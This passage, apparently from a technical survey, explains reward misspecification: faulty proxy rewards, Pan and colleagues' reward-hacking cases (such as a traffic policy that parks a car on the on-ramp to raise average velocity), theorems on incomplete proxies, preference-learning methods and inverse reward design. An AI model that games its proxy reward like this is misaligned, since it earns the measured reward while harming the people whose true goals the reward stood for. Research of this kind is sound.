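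Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell.

| Fault | Proxy | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Traffic: acceleration penalty too small | No |
| Wrong weight | Traffic: lane-change penalty too small | Yes |
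| Wrong weight | Pandemic: health cost too small | No |
| Wrong weight | Atari: smooth movement given too little weight | No |
| Stand-in | Traffic: velocity instead of commute time | Yes |
| Stand-in | Traffic: velocity measured only near the merge | Yes |
| Stand-in | Insulin: health risk instead of cost | Yes |
| Stand-in | Atari: survival with little shooting instead of game score | No |
| Omission | Pandemic: political cost ignored | Yes |

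Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five faults. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, and each wrong weight was tested at only one size of error. The risk from the Atari movement weight is also greater than the table shows, because in a separate test, training longer on that proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

A wrong weight or an omission can be harmless up to a point, as Skalse and colleagues show with the example of a cleaning robot. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the weights give the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order. If the true weights are (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) never reverses the robot's preference between two combinations. If the kitchen's true weight is 3, the proxy does reverse one. It scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen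 alone at 1, but the true values are 2.5 and 3.

Omitting features from the proxy works the same way. Suppose the true weights for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1). Leaving out the kitchen gives the proxy (1, 1, 0), which is unhackable. Leaving out the bedroom as well gives (1, 0, 0), which ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward for cleaning those two rooms is higher.

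In the traffic task, cars join a highway from an on-ramp, and the policy controls the acceleration of some of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which tests training methods on the same tasks, lists the reward weights. The proxy puts weights of (1, 1, 0.1) on velocity, acceleration and headway, the gap between cars. The true reward puts the same three weights on commute time, acceleration and headway. Comparing the weights would therefore not reveal the fault, which is that the proxy uses velocity instead of commute time.

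Pan and colleagues found that smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, the average velocity is 20. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25 and the average rises to 22.5. Each of those nine drivers saves ten seconds per kilometre, but the tenth never arrives. The stopped car can lower the average velocity by only a limited amount, but the average commute time keeps rising for as long as it waits. *Correlated Proxies* classifies this behaviour as reward hacking because the policy earns less true reward than ordinary human driving.

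The proxy reward in the pandemic task leaves out a political cost. The policy raises or lowers the severity of social distancing rules in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. Liu and colleagues give the proxy weights as 10 on infections, 0.1 on less severe restrictions and 0.01 on smooth changes between levels. The true reward adds the political cost with a weight of 10, the same as for infections. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But the public then faced strict rules when few people were visibly sick, which the true reward penalises as a political cost.

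Both faults become wrong weights if we list every feature that appears in the proxy or the true reward. For traffic, the features are velocity, commute time, acceleration and headway. The proxy weights are (1, 0, 1, 0.1) and the true weights are (0, 1, 1, 0.1). For the pandemic, with political cost placed second, the proxy weights are (10, 0, 0.1, 0.01) and the true weights are (10, 10, 0.1, 0.01). The direction argument then applies to both. In practice, a designer can correct a weight by changing a number only if the feature is already in the proxy. Learning with missing features is a separate problem.

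Whether a proxy is at fault also depends on whose preferences define the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger network reduced the risk but used so much insulin that its treatment cost more overall. A patient who cared only about health would not consider that proxy faulty.

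These failures occurred even when the two rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined. Of the tasks they tested, only the traffic task with velocity in place of commute time had a negative correlation. In some other tasks, the true reward fell even though it was strongly correlated with the proxy.

### Omitted attributes when resources are scarce

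The theorem on unhackable proxies shows that a harmful change exists, but not that an agent will make it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the harm is unavoidable under certain conditions.

In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses more of the resource. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value. The utility, resource and proxy functions are continuous.

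The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this outcome.

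In the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u, the robot can still raise the proxy value by slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to raise one it includes. Since no state with utility of at least u has a higher proxy value, this trade must push utility below u.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their plain sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Moving to (5, 5, 5, 5) raises utility to 20, but the proxy reaches its maximum at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is only 14.1, less than at the start. The loss is limited here because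 diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, while the theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can keep falling.

Utility in this example is linear with equal weights, so the theorem allows a linear reward but does not require one. The theorem does require curvature somewhere, and here the squares in the resource constraint provide it by making each extra unit of revenue displace more diversity than the last. If the constraint were also a plain sum, each unit of revenue would displace one unit of diversity, and utility would never fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition in which the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The condition also requires utility and resource use to be sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each additional unit of an attribute to use at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

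The theorem does not describe Alice's robot, which has two routes and can lose at most 14. It applies better to a system with many ways to keep shifting resources. Even then, intervention can prevent the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an increase in the proxy is also an increase in true utility if the robot holds all omitted attributes constant, but the designer would have to protect attributes she did not think to list. They also prove that regularly updating the proxy can keep utility rising if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough.

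### How much information a fixed proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must communicate to make a fixed proxy safe. In their model, the designer writes the proxy before the agent learns how the world works, and the agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward given what it has learned. The proxy and true rewards depend only on the outcome, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1.

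They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an untrained policy does little of anything; an untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there. A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something people would hate. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between these two levels. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

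I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v).

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. v is the average true reward from optimising the best reward function chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here those of two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

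Roughly, D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer must describe, because most will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound can be small. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is far less than an ordinary dataset can contain. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on v and p being extremely small in real environments, which the theorem does not establish.

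The bound also depends on how the true reward is structured. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within known groups share a reward but keeps the groups independent. A linear reward over a short list of features violates both assumptions, because the same weights determine the reward of every outcome. Alice could communicate her three true weights in 96 bits, using 32 bits for each. The bound is a problem for linear rewards only if the feature list fails to capture what the designer wants.

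Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's ability to optimise can make a poor proxy useful. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy carrying no more than that amount does better than the best uninformed policy when it is optimised at a suitable level of pressure. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies differ in true reward with positive probability. It shows that a suitable level exists, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward would still have to find it.

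## The view that weights should be settled before they are optimised

### The case for correcting the weights

The failures described so far came from agents that maximised a faulty reward exactly as written. One response is to correct the reward and leave the agent as it is. On this view, the written weights are the objective, and the designer revises them until they are right.

A linear reward is short enough to read. When the robot takes route C through the lava, Alice can trace the choice to a single weight, the zero on lava, and any value below −3 corrects it on that map. Another engineer can see the new value, dispute it and change it. If the robot inferred what Alice meant by the zero, its behaviour would also depend on its assumptions about her, and she would have to check those as well as the weights.

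Evidence about weights is also easy to collect. Alice may not know how many steps a grass cell is worth, but she can say which of two routes she prefers. Each answer rules out some weights without needing a theory of how she came to write the proxy.

Designers already correct rewards, mostly by hand through trial and error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* conjectures that this is slow and ad hoc, and requires expertise that many specialists in medicine or transport lack. Several recent methods replace this manual process with a defined procedure.

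### From objectives to features

In Shi and Knox's method, the designer starts from an ordinary description of the task. She lists every objective she can think of and asks why each one matters, until no answer leads to a more basic objective. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to shorten the trip, while avoiding tolls and saving fuel are both ways to lower its cost. She then finds at least one measurable quantity for each basic objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds. If no measure exists, she splits the objective into more concrete parts. If an agent could game a measure, she adds others, so that doing well on all of them requires roughly the intended behaviour.

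Alice might think of lava at this stage. Asking why the robot should avoid grass could lead her to the general objective of avoiding damage, and then to consider damage to the robot itself. But the procedure only helps her search, so she could finish it without thinking of lava.

The resulting list usually contains overlapping quantities, so in the second step the designer selects a smaller set. She draws a graph with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects, gives each one a cost of measurement, and marks those that the reward must account for. A quantity counts as covered if she selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and they are all covered. For example, if Alice wants the reward to reflect arrival time and battery use, and both depend only on the number of steps, selecting the number of steps covers both.

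Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers everything it must if and only if it blocks every path from a quantity with no causes to a marked quantity. The optimal selection is therefore a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time.

This step removes the kind of overlap that made it impossible to separate the weights on steps and battery use. But its result depends on the graph. If hills also drain the battery and Alice leaves them out, the procedure treats steps as a full substitute for battery use. On the earlier map with a hill, the robot would take the six-step route over the hill whatever penalty she put on steps, even if she preferred the flat route because it used less battery. Shi and Knox assume that experts or automated methods can determine the causal relationships.

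### Comparisons as cuts in weight space

The third step fits the weights. If a person prefers trajectory ξ to trajectory ξ′, her weights must satisfy

w·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0.

The weight vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each answer adds another half-space, and the weights that satisfy all the answers form a cone that narrows as answers are added. The answers don't determine the overall scale of the weights, so in Alice's case we can set the step weight to −1.

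The features of route A minus those of route B are (3, −4, 0). If Alice prefers A, then 3w₁ − 4w₂ ≥ 0, so if the step weight is −1, the grass weight must be at most −0.75. Her answer does not constrain the lava weight.

Two more comparisons bound the grass weight above and below. If Alice would still choose the eight-step detour over a five-step shortcut with only two grass cells, the grass weight is at most −1.5. If she would take the shortcut with one grass cell, the grass weight is at least −3. To bound the lava weight, she has to compare routes that differ in lava. If she prefers D to C, for example, the lava weight is at most −3.

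Randomly chosen questions soon become wasteful because earlier answers already imply the answers to most of them. Shi and Knox choose each question so that its boundary passes through the centre of the remaining region, and either answer then removes a large part of that region. They construct both options instead of selecting them from recorded behaviour, which lets them place the boundary where they want it.

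Existing methods of this kind need O(n log κ) questions, where n is the number of features and κ = nR/ε. R is the radius of the box that contains the weights at the start, and ε is the error the designer will accept. The number of questions therefore grows no faster than some constant times n log κ. With three features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 300 and n log₂ κ is about 25. Reducing ε to a tenth of that value adds about 10, while using thirty features at the original ε raises the figure to about 350. These figures have to be multiplied by the constant, which the notation leaves unspecified, to bound the number of questions.

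Central questions can be hard to answer. The boundary runs through the central weight vector, so the two options score equally under the current best estimate, and as the estimate improves they become nearly equal for the person too. If the grass weight is between −3 and −1.5, the midpoint is −2.25, and the next question might be whether Alice would walk nine extra steps to avoid four grass cells. Under her true weights, the penalty is 9 for the steps and 8 for the grass, so she should say no. A noisily rational chooser with β = 1 would get this wrong 27% of the time. Asking about ninety steps and forty cells would increase the difference in penalties, but she would then be judging routes unlike any the robot will take.

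If Alice gives the wrong answer, the framework limits the grass weight to between −3 and −2.25, which excludes the true value of −2. No later answer can restore it. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that their constraints never conflict, since each question cuts through the remaining region and either answer leaves some weights in place. But the lack of conflict also hides mistakes. After Alice's error, every later question would concern weights between −3 and −2.25, and her correct answers would move the estimate towards −2.25. The framework therefore needs a person who answers without error. Shi and Knox's paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with people.

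### Choosing questions that people can answer

A method can tolerate mistakes by keeping a posterior over weights instead of a region of possible weights, with the posterior based on the noisily rational model. One wrong answer then makes the true weights less probable but does not eliminate them.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this approach to find questions that are both informative and easy to answer. A popular earlier criterion, volume removal, favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. A robot that knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second may therefore ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which she can barely tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal, since nobody can predict the answer.

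They instead maximise the information gain, which for a question with answer q is

H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. This remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the options hard to choose between.

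Suppose the robot considers lava weights of 0 and −10 equally likely, knows the other two weights, and takes β to be 1. Asking Alice to choose between C and D has an information gain of 0.99 bits, because she would almost certainly choose C if the weight is 0 and D if it is −10. Asking about A and B gains nothing, because the lava weight does not affect her answer. Asking about two copies of the same route also gains nothing, because both terms in the information gain equal 1 bit and cancel.

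In four simulated environments, the agent learned the weights faster from questions chosen by information gain than from questions chosen by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both criteria with people, 15 in two of the simulations and 12 with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every case. In the two simulations, they also compared the resulting behaviour and preferred what the agent had learned from those questions. The same approach tells the agent to stop asking when no available question yields enough information to justify asking it. Information about the weights does not always help the agent choose an action, so the value of a question to the agent must be calculated separately.

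Even with a good criterion, the robot can only ask questions that the environment allows. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot vary the environment too. It draws several weight vectors from the posterior, computes the best trajectory for each, and keeps the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in imagined environments, for example by changing grass to gravel on a delivery robot's map. In simulations and a user study, the method learned rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. It could add lava to Alice's map only if someone had listed lava as a possible terrain.

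### Asking about imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that uses no environment. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of features as program code. They also estimate a plausible range for each feature's total over a trajectory. An imagined trajectory is a list of totals drawn from those ranges, and no one has to check that any behaviour could produce it. Alice could compare twelve steps and no lava cells with six steps and two lava cells before anyone had drawn the map.

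The two options in a question differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. If the answers contain no errors, each one restricts the weights to a half-space, and a linear program (a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the smallest and largest difference in score that the remaining weights allow. If both differences have the same sign, the answer is already known. Otherwise, the distance between them measures the disagreement. With a step weight of −1 and a lava weight anywhere from −10 to 0, D's score minus C's ranges from −6 to 14, a disagreement of 20. For noisy answers, the method uses the disagreement among several learned reward models.

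Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. They compared this with having a language model write the reward function directly from a detailed description of the true reward. With 2,000 noisy simulated answers, the imagined-trajectory method scored 0.74 on the insulin reward that prioritises health, against 0.21 for direct writing. On the pandemic reward without a political cost, the scores were 0.94 and 0.58. Direct writing scored higher where it already worked well, with 1.00 against 0.90 for average traffic speed and 0.84 against 0.71 for the insulin reward that prioritises cost.

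These simulated answers were unusually favourable. The true rewards apply to real transitions, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to fit a substitute that could judge imagined totals. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring. In a second test, which avoids this problem, a language model answered the questions after reading the kind of description a careful person might write. The resulting reward scored 0.85 on the health-focused insulin task, compared with 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same description. But on the traffic reward that balances speed and safe distances, it scored close to zero, while the directly written reward scored 0.27.

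The choice of features had a large effect. When the researchers replaced the designed features with the simulator's raw observations, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The raw observations included many irrelevant quantities, and the search for disagreement kept selecting questions about them. No one has yet tested the system with human answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible.

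### Features that people neglect

Even an error-free record of choices can mislead if the person was not paying attention to everything she cares about. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the arm pass close to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own reliability βᵢ:

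P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(ξ)).

The data depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ. If this product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature (wᵢ ≈ 0) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ ≈ 0). No number of similar demonstrations can distinguish these two explanations.

Merker and colleagues look for features that people may have neglected in their demonstrations. A feature should vary little between demonstrations if people control it carefully, and a lot if they neglect it. To judge how much variation suggests neglect, they simulate behaviour that does or does not optimise the feature and compare the spread. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations.

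Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when participants first watched its current behaviour. All twelve had heard the task's four goals beforehand, so knowing the goals was not enough. The changes are small, and naming the feature also let the learning rule give the new demonstrations more weight on that feature.

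The test for neglect would probably miss that Alice neglected lava. Every demonstration on her design map has a lava count of zero. If the simulated comparison included maps with lava, this lack of variation would look like careful control.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with comparisons, which demand less of the person. They sort the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant, and use this sorting to build a prior for the weights. The prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features. It is flat for neglected features, which discards the misleading evidence about them, and concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so maximising information gain automatically produces questions about them. The starting prior matters because many methods,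 including the one in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), combine demonstrations with later questions, and the first questions may go to correcting errors from the demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop, with one or two features neglected in ten initial demonstrations. Across 20 such set-ups, the new prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

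In simulation, an instruction to focus on the neglected features when answering helped at first, but when only one feature was neglected, the learned reward later got worse. The simulated person ignored everything except that feature, so the answers carried no information about how to trade it off against the others.

In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the new prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. The instruction also made the questions easier, although participants did not significantly prefer it overall. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

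The study did not test the whole process, because a simulated demonstrator supplied the faulty demonstrations and the researchers told the system which features were well taught and which were neglected. In the simulations, the system had to sort the features itself. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and left the robot with a worse starting point.

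### Repairing a proxy from preferences

The methods so far mostly build a reward from its features up. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a proxy that someone has already written and learns a correction:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is a neural network that can adjust the reward of any single transition. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well, as long as it provides a useful contrast.

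Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same preferences, so the training objective adds two penalties. The first keeps the correction small on both trajectories when the proxy ranked the pair correctly. The second applies when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, and keeps the correction small on the preferred trajectory, which favours lowering the reward of the worse one. Both penalties weaken as evidence accumulates.

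Suppose the reference policy takes route D. The proxy gives C a score of −6 and D a score of −12, but Alice prefers D. The method would keep D's score roughly unchanged and lower C's by more than 6, so the robot would take D. This works even if the proxy has no lava feature. But the comparison doesn't identify which part of C she dislikes, so the network might also penalise C's other cells, and the correction might not work on a new map.

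The paper proves a regret bound for a version of the method, assuming that a trajectory's true reward is linear in known features, that preferences follow the noisily rational model, and that the weights and features have known maximum lengths. Total regret over T rounds then grows roughly in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds would cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. The bound also requires extra exploration. When the two usual policies do not differ enough on features whose weights remain uncertain, the method must compare other policies that do.

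The experiments omit this exploration because it is intractable to compute for complex rewards, so the bound does not cover the version the researchers tested. Without the exploration, the method can stop too early. In the paper's example, the repaired policy beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, so further comparisons change nothing, even though an untried policy would be better.

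The tests covered the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The method matched or beat every alternative that learned from preferences, including those that learned a reward from scratch. Its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. But in the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

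Each round of the method used 361 preferences in the traffic task and grid world, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, all simulated from the true reward. Far fewer preferences can be enough when the reward is learned over a short list of features, but that list must include what the person cares about.

### What the methods need

| Method | Features | Answers | Other requirements |
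|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Knox | The designer derives them from her objectives | Free of errors | A correct causal graph |
| Bıyık and colleagues | The designer supplies them | May contain errors that fit the assumed model | Trajectories to compare |
| Tung and colleagues | The designer supplies them | May contain errors that fit the assumed model | An environment that the robot can vary in simulation |
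| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Language models write them | Error-free and noisy versions exist | A task description and the quantities an agent can observe |
| Merker and colleagues, *Asking Smarter Questions* | The designer supplies them | May contain errors, but the person must attend to the right features | Demonstrations and a correct sorting of the features |
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | The tested version needs no short list, but the regret bound assumes known features | May contain errors that fit the assumed model | A proxy, a reference policy and trajectories from both policies |

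All these methods allow for errors in the answers but not for changing preferences, because they assume that one fixed reward lies behind the answers. If Alice cares more about the lawn in spring than in winter, and the season is not a feature, her answers will imply different grass weights in each season, and asking more questions will not reconcile them.

The feature list is the harder requirement. If it contains lava, a single comparison between routes C and D moves Alice's lava weight from zero to −3 or below. If it omits lava, a method that learns weights for listed features can set the relative weights of steps and grass as precisely as she likes, but the robot will still take route C. Repairing the proxy with a network avoids the need for a list, but Alice must then see the robot's route through the lava, at least in simulation, before she can object.

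## The view that written weights are evidence about the intended ones

Alice could also protect the robot by telling it which map she was looking at when she wrote the weights. If that map had no lava, the robot has little reason to conclude from the zero weight on lava that she doesn't care whether it crosses lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a method called inverse reward design. The method treats the written weights as an observation, much as other methods treat a demonstration or an answer to a question, and infers a posterior over the weights the designer wants. They compare this to the way people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the robot interprets Alice's weights by considering what other weights she could have written and what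 each choice would have achieved on her map.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

The method starts from the reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto defined in 2010. The problem consists of a true reward r*, a world model M̃ for which the designer writes the reward, a set of possible proxies, and an agent model π(ξ | w̃, M̃), which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ when the agent receives the proxy weights w̃. The designer tries to choose a proxy that leads the agent to earn a high true reward in M̃.

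Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a reward other than the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer is limited and makes mistakes. In their inverse problem, the robot knows the design map, the available proxies, the agent model and the weights the designer wrote. It doesn't know the true reward, but it has a prior over possible ones.

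This view connects the written weights to the true ones by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour with a high true reward in the design environment. The proxy weights need not be numerically close to the true weights. On Alice's map, a lava weight of +1,000 would be as likely as −10, since neither affects the robot's route.

This view requires less of the designer than writing a reward that works everywhere. She only needs to provide the right incentives for one decision problem, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Marklund and colleagues' model has no separate design environment. Given the true reward, their proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts, so the agent can't use a design map to tell deliberate weights from accidental ones.

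### The likelihood and the posterior

Let φ̃ be the robot's feature expectations when it follows the proxy w̃ on the design map:

φ̃ = E[ φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(· | w̃, M̃) ].

The expected true reward of this behaviour is w*ᵀφ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then apply the noisily rational model to the designer, who now chooses among proxies instead of trajectories:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

Here β describes how good she is at reward design.

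To turn this into a probability, the robot must divide by the sum of the same expression over every proxy she could have written. If v stands for any such proxy and φ̃ᵥ for the features it produces, the normaliser for a candidate true weight vector w is

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃ᵥ) dv.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

The written weights enter this formula only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour on the design map lead to the same posterior, however different their weights are.

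One conference reviewer thought the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had confused the normaliser Z̃(w) with the normaliser in Bayes' rule, which is an integral over the possible true weights. The robot can ignore that integral when comparing candidates because it is the same for all of them, but it has to compute Z̃(w), which differs from one candidate to the next. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors clarified this.

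### The inference on routes A and B

Suppose the robot knows that the step weight is −1 and considers two grass weights, −2 and −0.5, equally likely. Alice can write either one. Let β = 1, and let the robot always take the best route under the proxy. If Alice writes −2, the robot takes route A around the lawn. If she writes −0.5, route A scores −8 and route B scores −5 − 2 = −7, so the robot takes route B across the lawn.

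| True grass weight | True reward if she writes −2 (route A) | True reward if she writes −0.5 (route B) | Probability that she writes −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −13 | 0.993 |
| −0.5 | −8 | −7 | 0.269 |

When the robot sees −2, the posterior probability that −2 is the true weight is 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.269), or about 0.79. The robot keeps some doubt because a designer who wanted −0.5 would lose only 1 unit of reward by writing −2. A designer who wanted −2 would lose 5 units by writing −0.5, so if Alice had written −0.5, the robot could have been 99% sure she meant it.

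The result depends on how reliable the robot takes Alice to be. The posterior for −2 is 0.57 at β = 0.1 and 0.993 at β = 5. The result also depends on which weights the robot compares. If the candidates were −2 and −3, both would produce route A, so seeing −2 would leave each at 50%, whereas a robot that took the number literally would rule out −3.

Now suppose there are also two candidate lava weights, 0 and −10, again with equal priors, and Alice can write any of the four combinations. Neither design route touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither the robot's route nor the true reward of that route. After Alice writes (−1, −2, 0), the posterior is 39% for (−1, −2, 0), 39% for (−1, −2, −10), and 11% for each of the two vectors with a grass weight of −0.5. The robot has learned something about the grass weight, but it still assigns 50% to each lava weight.

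The method does not need the maximum-entropy assumption, under which the robot itself follows the noisily rational model with β = 1. The definition allows any agent model, including the robot in this example, which always takes the best route. Under the maximum-entropy model, a robot given −0.5 would take route B only 73% of the time, and the posterior for −2 would be 0.75 instead of 0.79.

### Approximating the normaliser

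The normaliser is a sum of two terms when there are two proxies, but an integral when the weights range continuously. Evaluating the integrand at a single point requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under that proxy. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations.

**Sampling proxies.** The first approximation draws a finite set of weight vectors wᵢ, finds the features φᵢ that the robot produces under each, and replaces the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself, with the features φ_w that the robot produces when it optimises w:

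Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ).

The 2017 paper prints the first term as wᵀφ_w, without the exponential. This must be a misprint, because it can make the probability negative. For a grass weight of −2, that term would be −8, while the exponential terms for routes A and B add up to less than 0.001, so the normaliser would be negative. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis includes the exponential.

The thesis also suggests why including the candidate helps. The largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum fairly well, and no achievable behaviour contributes a larger term under w than the one that optimises w. A random sample could miss that behaviour, which would make the normaliser too small and the candidate look too probable. In the two-proxy example, the sum already includes each candidate's best route, so the extra term only counts that route twice and moves the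 posterior from 0.79 to 0.76.

**Summing over trajectories.** The second approximation replaces the proxies with the trajectories themselves:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

Dividing exp(β wᵀφ̃) by this quantity is the same as raising exp(wᵀφ̃) / ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ to the power β. That is the likelihood of β separate demonstrations with average features φ̃, under the model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy on the design map, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the result. The number of demonstrations, β, is larger when Alice is assumed to be better at reward design.

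For routes A and B with β = 1, the imagined demonstrations again give 0.79, because each of the two proxies produces a different route. At β = 5, they give 0.999, while the exact calculation gives 0.993.

The gap can be wider if many proxies lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Alice can write any grass weight between −3 and 0. Three quarters of this range sends the robot along route A, so a designer who wants −0.5 would end up with route A 52% of the time instead of 27%. Seeing −2 is therefore weaker evidence, and the exact posterior falls to 0.66. The sum over trajectories still gives 0.79 because it counts each route once, regardless of how many proxies lead to it.

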